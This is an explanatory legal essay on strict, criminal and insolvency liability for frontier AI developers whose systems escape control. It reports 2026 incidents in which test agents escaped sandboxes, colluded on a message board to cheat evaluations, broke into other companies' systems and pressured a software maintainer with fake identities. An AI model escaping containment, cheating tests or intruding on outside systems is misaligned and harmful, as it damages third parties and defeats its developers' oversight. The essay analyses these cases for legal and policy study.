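# Strict and criminal liability for AI developers that lose control of dangerous systems

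## What is being proposed, and what do the legal terms mean?

Courts use liability law to decide who pays for harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes and whether anyone goes to prison for it. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models now run as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, opening websites and using accounts, and which can do damage that nobody asked for. Darryl Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) recounts how agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

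Under one possible response, a frontier developer that loses control of a dangerous system would become insolvent and the people who run it would face prosecution, even if nobody proved that any of them was careless. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time.

The proposal has four parts. Strict civil liability makes the company pay for the harm however careful it was. Forced insolvency puts the company out of business even if it could have paid. Personal criminal liability puts named executives on trial. An automatic trigger is a defined event, or an official finding, that imposes the consequences without further argument about blame. A legislature could pass any one of these and reject the rest, and most writers on the subject ask for only one or two.

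A hypothetical case helps distinguish the legal terms. A developer is testing a new model's hacking skill inside a sealed computer environment. The model escapes, reaches the internet and breaks into a hospital network, where it corrupts patient records and disables the scheduling system for a week. Hospitals cancel operations and two patients die. Repairs, lost income and the families' claims come to $500 million. The developer has $40 billion in assets and had followed every safety practice then common in the industry.

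### Who pays for the hospital?

The hospitals and the families would start with civil law, in which one party sues another, usually for money. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, and damages are the money a court awards for it. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the hospitals must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. They might well lose, because this developer did what its competitors did. Following industry custom helps a defendant, although it does not settle what counts as reasonable.

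Under strict liability, the developer pays the $500 million however careful it was, as long as the hospitals prove that the model did the damage and what the damage cost. Courts have long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that courts should also treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity. Strict liability covers only foreseeable harms that come from whatever makes the activity dangerous, so it would cover the break-in at the hospital but not a technician's fall from a ladder in the developer's data centre.

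Strict liability also allows some defences. For example, the developer might avoid liability by proving that a saboteur had opened the test environment from outside. Absolute liability allows few or no such defences. A cloud company that hosted the test might also be a defendant. If the two companies' liability is joint and several, the hospitals can collect the whole sum from either one, which must then recover a share from the other.

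The law professor Gabriel Weil uses driving to explain why people might be made to pay for harm even when they were careful (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, AXRP podcast, 2024). A driver who expects to pay for a crash has a reason not to text or speed, and also a reason to skip a trip that isn't worth the risk. Negligence law discourages texting and speeding but does little to discourage the trip, because a driver who takes reasonable care pays nothing, however pointless the journey. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the trip is the decision to build or test the model at all.

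The other argument for strict liability concerns evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories know what choices were made about design, training and safety. The stated purpose of its model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), is strict liability for catastrophic harm, which is the civil part of the proposal without the criminal part. Courts probably will not impose strict liability without new legislation. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not do so under current law.

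Negligence and strict liability are both meant only to compensate the hospitals for the harm done. To go further, a court would have to award punitive damages, which are sums beyond that compensation, meant to punish or deter.

### Who goes to prison?

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, the standard of proof is higher than in a civil case, and a conviction leads to a sentence, which can be a fine or, for a human being, possibly prison. According to Slabe, a conviction publicly condemns the conduct, whereas damages move money between two parties without judging that the conduct was wrong. A conviction can also support orders that a damages award does not, such as the withdrawal of a model or probation during which the company must build a compliance programme under supervision.

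Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. The usual grades, from most to least serious, are intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. In the hospital case, an executive who wanted the model to attack the hospital acted with intention, and one who was practically certain that it would attack acted with knowledge. An executive who saw a serious and unjustified risk of a breakout and ran the test anyway was reckless. One who missed the risk was criminally negligent if missing it fell far below the standard of a reasonable person. On the facts given, the developer's leaders may fit none of these descriptions. Only strict criminal liability, which means conviction without proof of any guilty state of mind, would be certain to cover them. Slabe notes that American courts have mostly limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

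"Strict liability" names two different things, which are often confused. The confusion surfaced in the replies to *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that appeared after the Hugging Face intrusion. One commenter pointed out that the owner of a dog that bites someone should pay for the stitches, but that it would be deranged to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. The post proposes something in between. Whoever deploys a model would be liable for the model's acts, in civil and criminal law, as though the company had done them itself. Where a crime requires intent, a court would look for it in the model, which keeps a form of the mens rea requirement but removes the need for a guilty human.

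It also matters who would be prosecuted. A company can be convicted of a crime, and the LessWrong post is mainly about companies. It predicts fines and notes that chief executives rarely go to prison when their firms are found guilty. Slabe's proposal also targets companies, through a failure-to-prevent offence, which makes it a crime not to prevent a wrong. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. The developer in the hospital case would have a fair chance with that defence. Under the severe rule, it would have no such defence, and its executives would be tried too.

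Others want to prosecute individuals and see no need for a new kind of liability. The economist Dean Baker argues in *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026) that the laws to deal with AI harms already exist and that state prosecutors should prepare to use them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes further in Fortune (2026), arguing that building a system that could go rogue and kill people is itself endangerment, so prosecution should be possible. On that view, creating the danger is the crime, even if the hospital is never harmed. Neither argument depends on whether the company goes bankrupt.

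### Limited liability and insolvency

A company is a legal person separate from its owners, with its own property and debts. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who bought $10 million of the developer's shares may lose all of it, but the hospitals cannot claim the investor's house. An executive who did not personally commit the wrong does not owe the company's debt either, and keeps past salary and the proceeds of any shares already sold. These protections are not a defence to a criminal charge, which is one reason for combining prison and insolvency in one proposal.

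The shield also works between companies. A developer can place its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little, and a commenter on the LessWrong post foresaw shell corporations set up to absorb the liability of dangerous models. (An unlimited liability corporation, whose owners would answer for its debts with their own property, would take the shield away.)

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Insolvency can lead to several legal processes, which do not necessarily end the business. In a liquidation, an official sells the assets and pays the creditors in a fixed order. In a reorganisation, the company keeps trading while creditors accept less than they are owed, often in exchange for shares. In a receivership, a court or the government appoints a manager to take control. In each case the old shareholders usually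 lose their entire investment, but the model that attacked the hospital may well survive, perhaps under a new owner who bought it cheaply.

The example shows why forced insolvency is separate from strict liability. The $500 million debt is 1.25% of the developer's assets, so under strict liability alone the company pays it and stays in business. Forced insolvency makes the company fail even though it could have compensated every victim in full, so the extra loss is a punishment.

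If the harm were instead $100 billion, the company would become insolvent even without a special rule, and $60 billion of the damages would go unpaid. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. The Noema essay gives the example of a system that kills a million people, and concludes that compensation would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance.

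### Has anyone proposed automatic insolvency?

Automatic insolvency, in the strict sense, is a rule under which the trigger itself puts the company into insolvency proceedings or creates a debt larger than its assets. No known bill contains such a rule, and no paper or essay seems to have proposed it, but its legal parts exist separately. Some catastrophe bonds, for example, already use a trigger of this kind, and their investors lose their money when an earthquake reaches a stated magnitude, whether or not anyone was at fault.

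The nearest legislative text is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would ban artificial superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until new federal safety rules exist, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, but is unlikely to pass Congress. Companies that violate or try to evade the bans and pauses would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals who do so would face up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The summary compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

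That looks like the severe rule, but it differs in two ways. First, the penalties apply only if a developer breaks the law, so one that complied and still lost control of its model would not face them. Second, the corporate death penalty is different from insolvency. MeriTalk describes it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and ends its business for good. A solvent company can also be dissolved, and ordinarily it then pays its creditors and its shareholders divide the remainder. In the hospital case, the owners could therefore keep about $39.5 billion unless the law also confiscated the surplus.

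The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz approaches liability through damages in *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution. Mowshowitz suggests that a developer should be strictly liable if its AI system does something to third parties that would be a crime for a human with mens rea, perhaps with an exception where someone had actively fooled the system. A company whose AI started attacking people could then be "pretty bankrupted", and criminal liability might carry over as well. Bankruptcy here may result from very large debts, but the law would not order it, and the developer in the hospital case would survive.

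### The reasons for such severity

The case for such a harsh rule is that some harms are too large for a company to pay for, and that managers gain from risk without bearing the loss. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) names the first problem, known as the judgment-proof problem, among the causes of underinvestment in safety at frontier companies. Suppose a test by the invented developer has a one in a thousand chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company cannot lose more than its $40 billion, so its own expected loss is only $40 million. A $70 million safeguard that removed the danger would be worth buying for the public but not for the shareholders. Automatic insolvency cannot collect the missing $60 billion, so it would have to make up the difference earlier, by taking the whole company after a smaller and more likely accident such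 as the one at the hospital. Prosecution addresses the managers, who may have already collected their pay and sold shares by the time anything goes wrong. Baker describes them as choosing to endanger other people's lives and property for personal profit, and wants them to know before they take the risk that they could go to jail for it.

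## What can existing law do when a developer loses control?

Baker thinks prosecutors already have the laws they need. In the summer of 2026, three frontier developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, so there are now real incidents to which those laws might apply.

### What the companies disclosed

The worst intrusion began during a test of how well several OpenAI models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The agents left the test environment to look for material that would help them pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to 10 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk.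 The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the quality of the company's safeguards, which a court would most need to know about.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

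OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, its staff started investigating unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

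The cost is hard to determine. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) gives estimates of between $4 million and $15 million for that time, though OpenAI may have taken it from its research budget. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and a full record of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The $100 million demand is weak evidence of what Hugging Face lost.

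Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions into real organisations over six runs, with the earliest intrusion in April. In the most serious, a Claude model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases rather than three.

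On 5 August, it emerged that one of Meta's models had hacked another company after Irregular, an outside testing firm, mistakenly gave it internet access (Reuters, 2026). According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model also changed the victim's internal systems. The earlier intrusions by Anthropic's models had also happened in Irregular's test environments.

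A company can lose control of a model that another company built. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Ahmed (2026) writes in *‘Going rogue’* that the institute's agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some of the later disclosures were much milder. On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had used public information on Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau, and that it had found no sign of a compromise. But Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had made a crude and unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department site.

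### Hacking law and the missing intention

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Other parts of the Act punish damage, and one covers damage that the intruder causes recklessly, but even then the access itself must be intentional.

According to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026), a human who did what the agents did would probably have broken the Act. But OpenAI's staff intended to run a test in a closed environment and, on the published facts, none of them meant to enter Hugging Face's computers or knew that the agents were doing so. The warnings in May and June might support an accusation of recklessness about containment, but the Act has no offence of recklessly letting a program escape.

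No court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program carries out an intrusion that no human ordered, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In August a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act against Perplexity, whose agents had accessed private Amazon accounts. Those agents were working for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance for cases in which a model leaves its test environment.

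Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that prosecutors who cannot prove actual knowledge can instead prove wilful blindness, which means that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts that made the conduct unlawful. Someone at OpenAI would have had to suspect that agents were breaking into other companies and choose not to check. Poor monitoring alone is not enough.

A civil lawsuit in California makes almost the same accusation. On 29 September, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law, relying partly on its hacking law, Penal Code section 502. That section covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes the access. LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according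 to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

LASST also cites a California law in force since January 2026, under which a developer or user of AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The California law will probably help LASST less than it seems to, because LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

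In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires that the defendant intend to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that does the hacking.

Criminal law punishes recklessness when people die. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people burned to death in a Pinto, but a jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging Uber. Just Security concludes from such cases that liability depends on how predictable the specific harm was and how the defendant responded to warnings. OpenAI had warnings, but its agents killed nobody, so prosecutors could not charge it with homicide.

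### Could the company be guilty if no employee was?

A corporation has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the guilty mind of someone who works for it. Under the US rule, respondeat superior, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee, even a junior one, commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. In England, the offender must be a senior manager acting within the scope of their authority, which is narrower than the US rule even though Parliament recently widened it. As Slabe points out, an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager, and both rules require a human with a guilty mind.

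American prosecutors could try to establish the required state of mind by combining what several people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together the knowledge of different employees. OpenAI's knowledge was similarly scattered. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff handled the June alert, and the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what the agents' messages meant. Combined, this shows that the company knew agents were misbehaving and had reached the internet, but not that it intended to enter Hugging Face's servers.

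The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes changing the law so that, where a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct counts as the company's own, much as if the system were an employee. Courts could then infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. All existing corporate criminal law would apply, without a new offence.

Slabe calls this an elegant fix but raises three objections. A company's precautions would not affect its guilt. The pattern of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. Prosecutors would still have to show that the agents' behaviour met the definition of an existing crime.

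Diamantis's test may also be hard to apply to the Hugging Face case, because it depends on control and OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A court could still find that OpenAI had some control, since it chose the model, the task and the computers, and could have switched everything off. Benefit is harder to show, because although OpenAI gained from running tests, agents that cheat make the results unreliable, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their score.

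### A negligence claim, step by step

Negligence doesn't require intent, so it fits these incidents better than hacking law. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and thereby caused a type of loss that the law compensates.

Breach looks like the easiest part to prove. The June alert is awkward for OpenAI, and so is its statement, in a heading of its August technical report, that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs "sounds like 101". Anthropic conceded that checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

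A developer would reply that it has to test models without safeguards to learn what they can do, and that OpenAI's agents used a flaw nobody knew about. This reply would be somewhat persuasive for a test in April but will be much less so for one in December, because each disclosure, including those by competitors, changes what a developer ought to foresee. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

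Hugging Face also would not necessarily need to explain how the model works internally to prove fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could infer fault from the circumstances when an autonomous car runs a red light. An agent's presence in a third party's database is similar evidence.

Causation is more complicated. In California, OpenAI could no longer argue that the agents acted on their own, but it could still argue that its conduct did not lead to the loss or that others share the blame. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, Irregular is an obvious candidate for sharing the blame. A defendant might also point to weak security at the company that was hacked.

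The main obstacle is the kind of loss, which also affects whether OpenAI owed a duty at all. Courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning financial harm that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to compensate businesses that lost income, but suffered no property damage, when a huge leak drove their customers out of the area. Courts make exceptions, mainly for parties with a special relationship, and lawyers can argue about whether altered or stolen data counts as damaged property.

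Hugging Face's likely losses were staff time, the replacement of credentials and perhaps some trust. A negligence claim would not require proof of intention, but if no property was damaged, Hugging Face may be unable to recover much of this loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss and allows victims to sue for it, but it requires intention. The Act also forbids civil claims for the negligent design of software.

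### Product liability needs a product

American product liability law makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, in principle without proof that the seller was careless. Plaintiffs have started to use it against AI developers. The complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) pleads negligence as well as strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In many states, though, a plaintiff proves a design defect by showing that a reasonable, safer design was available, so much of the dispute is still about whether the developer took reasonable care.

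Product liability law applies to those who sell or distribute products. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research model for OpenAI's internal use, so OpenAI had not sold it to anyone. Product liability is therefore least useful while a model is still internal, which is when its developer knows the least about it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

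However, only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. In the invented hospital case, the two patients' families could claim under the directive if the model was defective and on the European market, but the hospitals could not recover their lost income.

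### Who has acted so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over the intrusions. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. The Independent Tribune reports that Delangue has no plans to sue. Slabe considers that rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, and notes that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage.

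State attorneys general stepped in instead, and in August fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026) reports that they told the company to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 20 August, with a deadline of 14 September. Its sixteen requests included one for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the subpoena relies on a single state statute, which prohibits deceptive trade practices.

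Consumer law of this kind addresses loss of control indirectly, by punishing companies for misleading people. The case therefore depends on what OpenAI had promised about its safeguards. A developer that said little about safety would be harder to punish under such a law, even if its tests were more dangerous.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI claimed to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI's August account credits its own monitoring.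 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

The remedies are modest compared with prison or insolvency. Under the unfair competition law that both California suits use, a private plaintiff such as LASST can win an injunction but not damages. The state can also collect civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. A court might instead count the number of people misled, which could make the sum much larger.

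The state's other claim, public nuisance, may matter more. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, and a court can order the defendant to end it. Courts have not yet decided whether this old doctrine covers unsafe AI testing. If they accept that it does, California could force OpenAI to change how it runs its tests without proving what any particular victim lost.

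### What the present rules leave out

The clearest gap in existing law is that a developer that carelessly, or even recklessly, runs a test from which agents break into other people's computers has probably committed no hacking offence in the United States or Britain, unless someone intended or knew of the access. Baker is right that state officials have laws to use, but so far they have used them to seek documents, injunctions and civil penalties, none of which puts an executive at risk of prison.

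Victims are least likely to be compensated for the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion that causes no injury or physical damage. Some won't claim at all, because they depend on the developer or never notice the intrusion. The organisations that Anthropic told about intrusions learned of them only because Anthropic had looked for them. The new state reporting laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack.

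The careful developer in the hospital case would also not be liable to the families for negligence. To recover damages, the families would probably need a court to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity.

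## What would count as losing control, and who would decide?

Under the severe rule, liability doesn't depend on whether the developer was careful, so the definition of losing control has to determine when the company fails and its executives face trial. The term is less simple than it sounds, because a court would want to know what limits the developer had set for its system and how late is too late to stop it.

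The July intrusions show why a system's limits are hard to establish. In KQED's summary, OpenAI told its models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Not telling a model to do something is different from forbidding it. A developer that never wrote down its limits could claim afterwards that its system had stayed within them.

### Harm, events, findings and capabilities

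A legislature could set a threshold of harm instead of defining loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the ARCH Act, applies once an AI model causes the death of "one hundred (100) or more persons", substantial injury or illness to 500, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It adds up the harm from all of a developer's models over any twelve months, so many small accidents can together reach the threshold. Deaths and losses are fairly easy to count, but a model that caused this much harm by doing exactly what a terrorist asked would also meet the threshold, even if its developer never lost control of it.

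The hospital case, with two deaths and $500 million in losses, falls below all three numerical thresholds. The developer would be liable under the Act only if a court decided that the attack was a "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", a fourth test that has no numerical threshold.

The law could instead tie liability to a specific event. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A hacking incident is a fairly clear event, but it's only one of the things an uncontrolled system might do.

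California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. These incidents include "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act does not define loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes closest, covering a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

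Because SB 53 requires an injury, OpenAI can argue that it had nothing to report in July. Legislators chose this deliberately. An analysis for the California Legislature lists a late amendment that narrowed some incidents to those that actually result in harm. One other clause might have covered the intrusion. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A good lawyer could dispute whether the intrusion met each of these conditions. Arnold and Llerena, writing for Lawfare, took the incident as evidence that developers need stricter duties to share information.

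The European Union's approach is broader. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that loss of control is one of four "specified" risks that companies following it must always assess. It is hard to say whether OpenAI lost control in this sense. The company could have shut the agents down at any time, but it plainly wasn't directing them. Loss of control under this definition could also go unnoticed for months, so the definition works for a risk assessment but gives no date on which a company would become insolvent.

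An official could decide instead. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The power would cover systems the department deems capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under both bills the official could stop a model, but the finding alone would not bankrupt anyone or send them to prison.

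Finally, the law could apply once a system has a certain capability, before it does any harm. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written for the United Kingdom, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, was narrower because it also required a system to be able to "upend international stability". The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the newer bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

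It is hard to test whether a model could defeat the British army, so the bill also restricts four "precursor skills", such as breaking into computer systems or acquiring money without meaningful human direction. In the United States, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a capability that a new federal department would make companies remove. Skills like these are easier to measure, but AI systems already have some of them. The agents that entered Hugging Face, for example, could break into computer systems.

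### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

Since the 1960s, American nuclear law has had an official trigger that makes it easier to claim on the nuclear insurance system. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", people claiming for damage no longer have to prove negligence. Defendants can't argue that a victim contributed to the injury, and victims get longer to sue. Victims must still prove what they lost and that the accident caused it. The declaration doesn't impose a penalty on anyone.

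Under this test, the NRC must find both that substantial radiation got beyond the site and that people or property outside it have suffered, or probably will suffer, substantial damage (Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*). Under the agency's regulations, for example, a projected whole-body dose above 20 rem counts as a substantial release, and $5 million of damage beyond the site counts as substantial damage.

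On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. More than a year later, the NRC (1980) ruled that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had escaped. Its staff had calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest, and even that dose was below the threshold. The largest dose that any real person received was probably about 75 millirem, less than 0.5% of the threshold.

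Even this fairly technical trigger left a good deal to the commissioners' judgement. Lawyers for people suing over the accident said that a child who stayed at the site boundary, always downwind, during about 40 days of iodine releases would have received a large enough thyroid dose to meet the threshold. The commissioners rejected this scenario as unrealistic. They also said they treated the thresholds as a guide to the meaning of "substantial" rather than as rigid levels.

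The NRC never decided whether the damage was substantial. The lawsuits claimed for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, which the NRC found extremely difficult to estimate. By 2000, according to Travers, payments for damages and expenses had passed $70 million, fourteen times the threshold. Congress had expected a bad accident to release a lot of radiation quickly, but most of these payments were for the evacuation.

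The commissioners admitted to reservations about their criteria. In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives, two of which would have lowered the dose threshold from 20 rem to 5, but it abandoned all three in 2000. The campaign group Public Citizen, which had petitioned for a change, issued a press release titled *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

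An AI law could go wrong in the same way. If legislators expect deaths and base the threshold on them, the law will miss an incident in which AI agents break into dozens of companies and hurt no one. Who decides is also a problem. Congress barred the courts from reviewing the NRC's decision so that victims would get a quick answer. That may be acceptable when the decision only removes some defences in a civil case, but it would be much harder to justify if the decision closed a company. For a serious crime, an American jury would have to decide every element itself, regardless of what an agency had decided.

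### Six test cases

The table applies a simple version of each trigger to six cases. The harm threshold uses the ARCH Act's figures. The event trigger is any action outside the developer's limits. The official finding comes from a regulator that can weigh all the facts. The capability trigger is the ability to break into computer networks without human direction. An open model is one whose developer has published its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. In the cases of the stolen model, the altered model and the user's order, the model goes on to kill 150 people.

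| Case | Should it count? | Harm threshold | Defined event | Official finding | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 intrusions | Yes | Misses them | Includes them | Probably includes them, after an inquiry | Applies before the test starts |
| Harmless escape, stopped within minutes | No | Leaves it out | Wrongly includes it | Can leave it out | Wrongly includes it |
| Stolen model weights | Debatable | Includes them | Unclear | Up to the regulator | Applies before the theft |
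| Open model altered by others | Debatable | Includes it for five years, if the harm was foreseeable | Unclear | Up to the regulator | Misses skills that others add |
| User ordered the harmful act | No | Wrongly includes it | Leaves it out, unless the user got round safeguards | Can leave it out | Wrongly includes it |
| Slow loss of control, no single event | Yes | Misses it unless enough harm falls within a year | Misses it | May include it, late | Includes it only if the model has a listed skill |

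The event trigger handles the July intrusions best, but it is far too sensitive for a penalty as severe as insolvency. If the first of the 80 or more losses of control alleged in California's complaint had made OpenAI insolvent, the company would probably have closed before anyone at Hugging Face noticed a problem. A narrower trigger, the first unauthorised effect on a person or computer outside the developer's own systems, would exclude the harmless escape but still cover the July intrusions.

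Theft is harder to classify, because the thief does control the model. SB 53 lists stolen weights separately from loss of control. Poor security might be a good reason to make the developer pay the victims, but it's a different failing from building a system that nobody can direct. The developer of an open model gave up control deliberately and can't take the model back. The ARCH Act would make that developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm for five years after release, but only if the harm was "reasonably foreseeable", so a court would have to decide what harm the developer could have expected from strangers' changes to the model.

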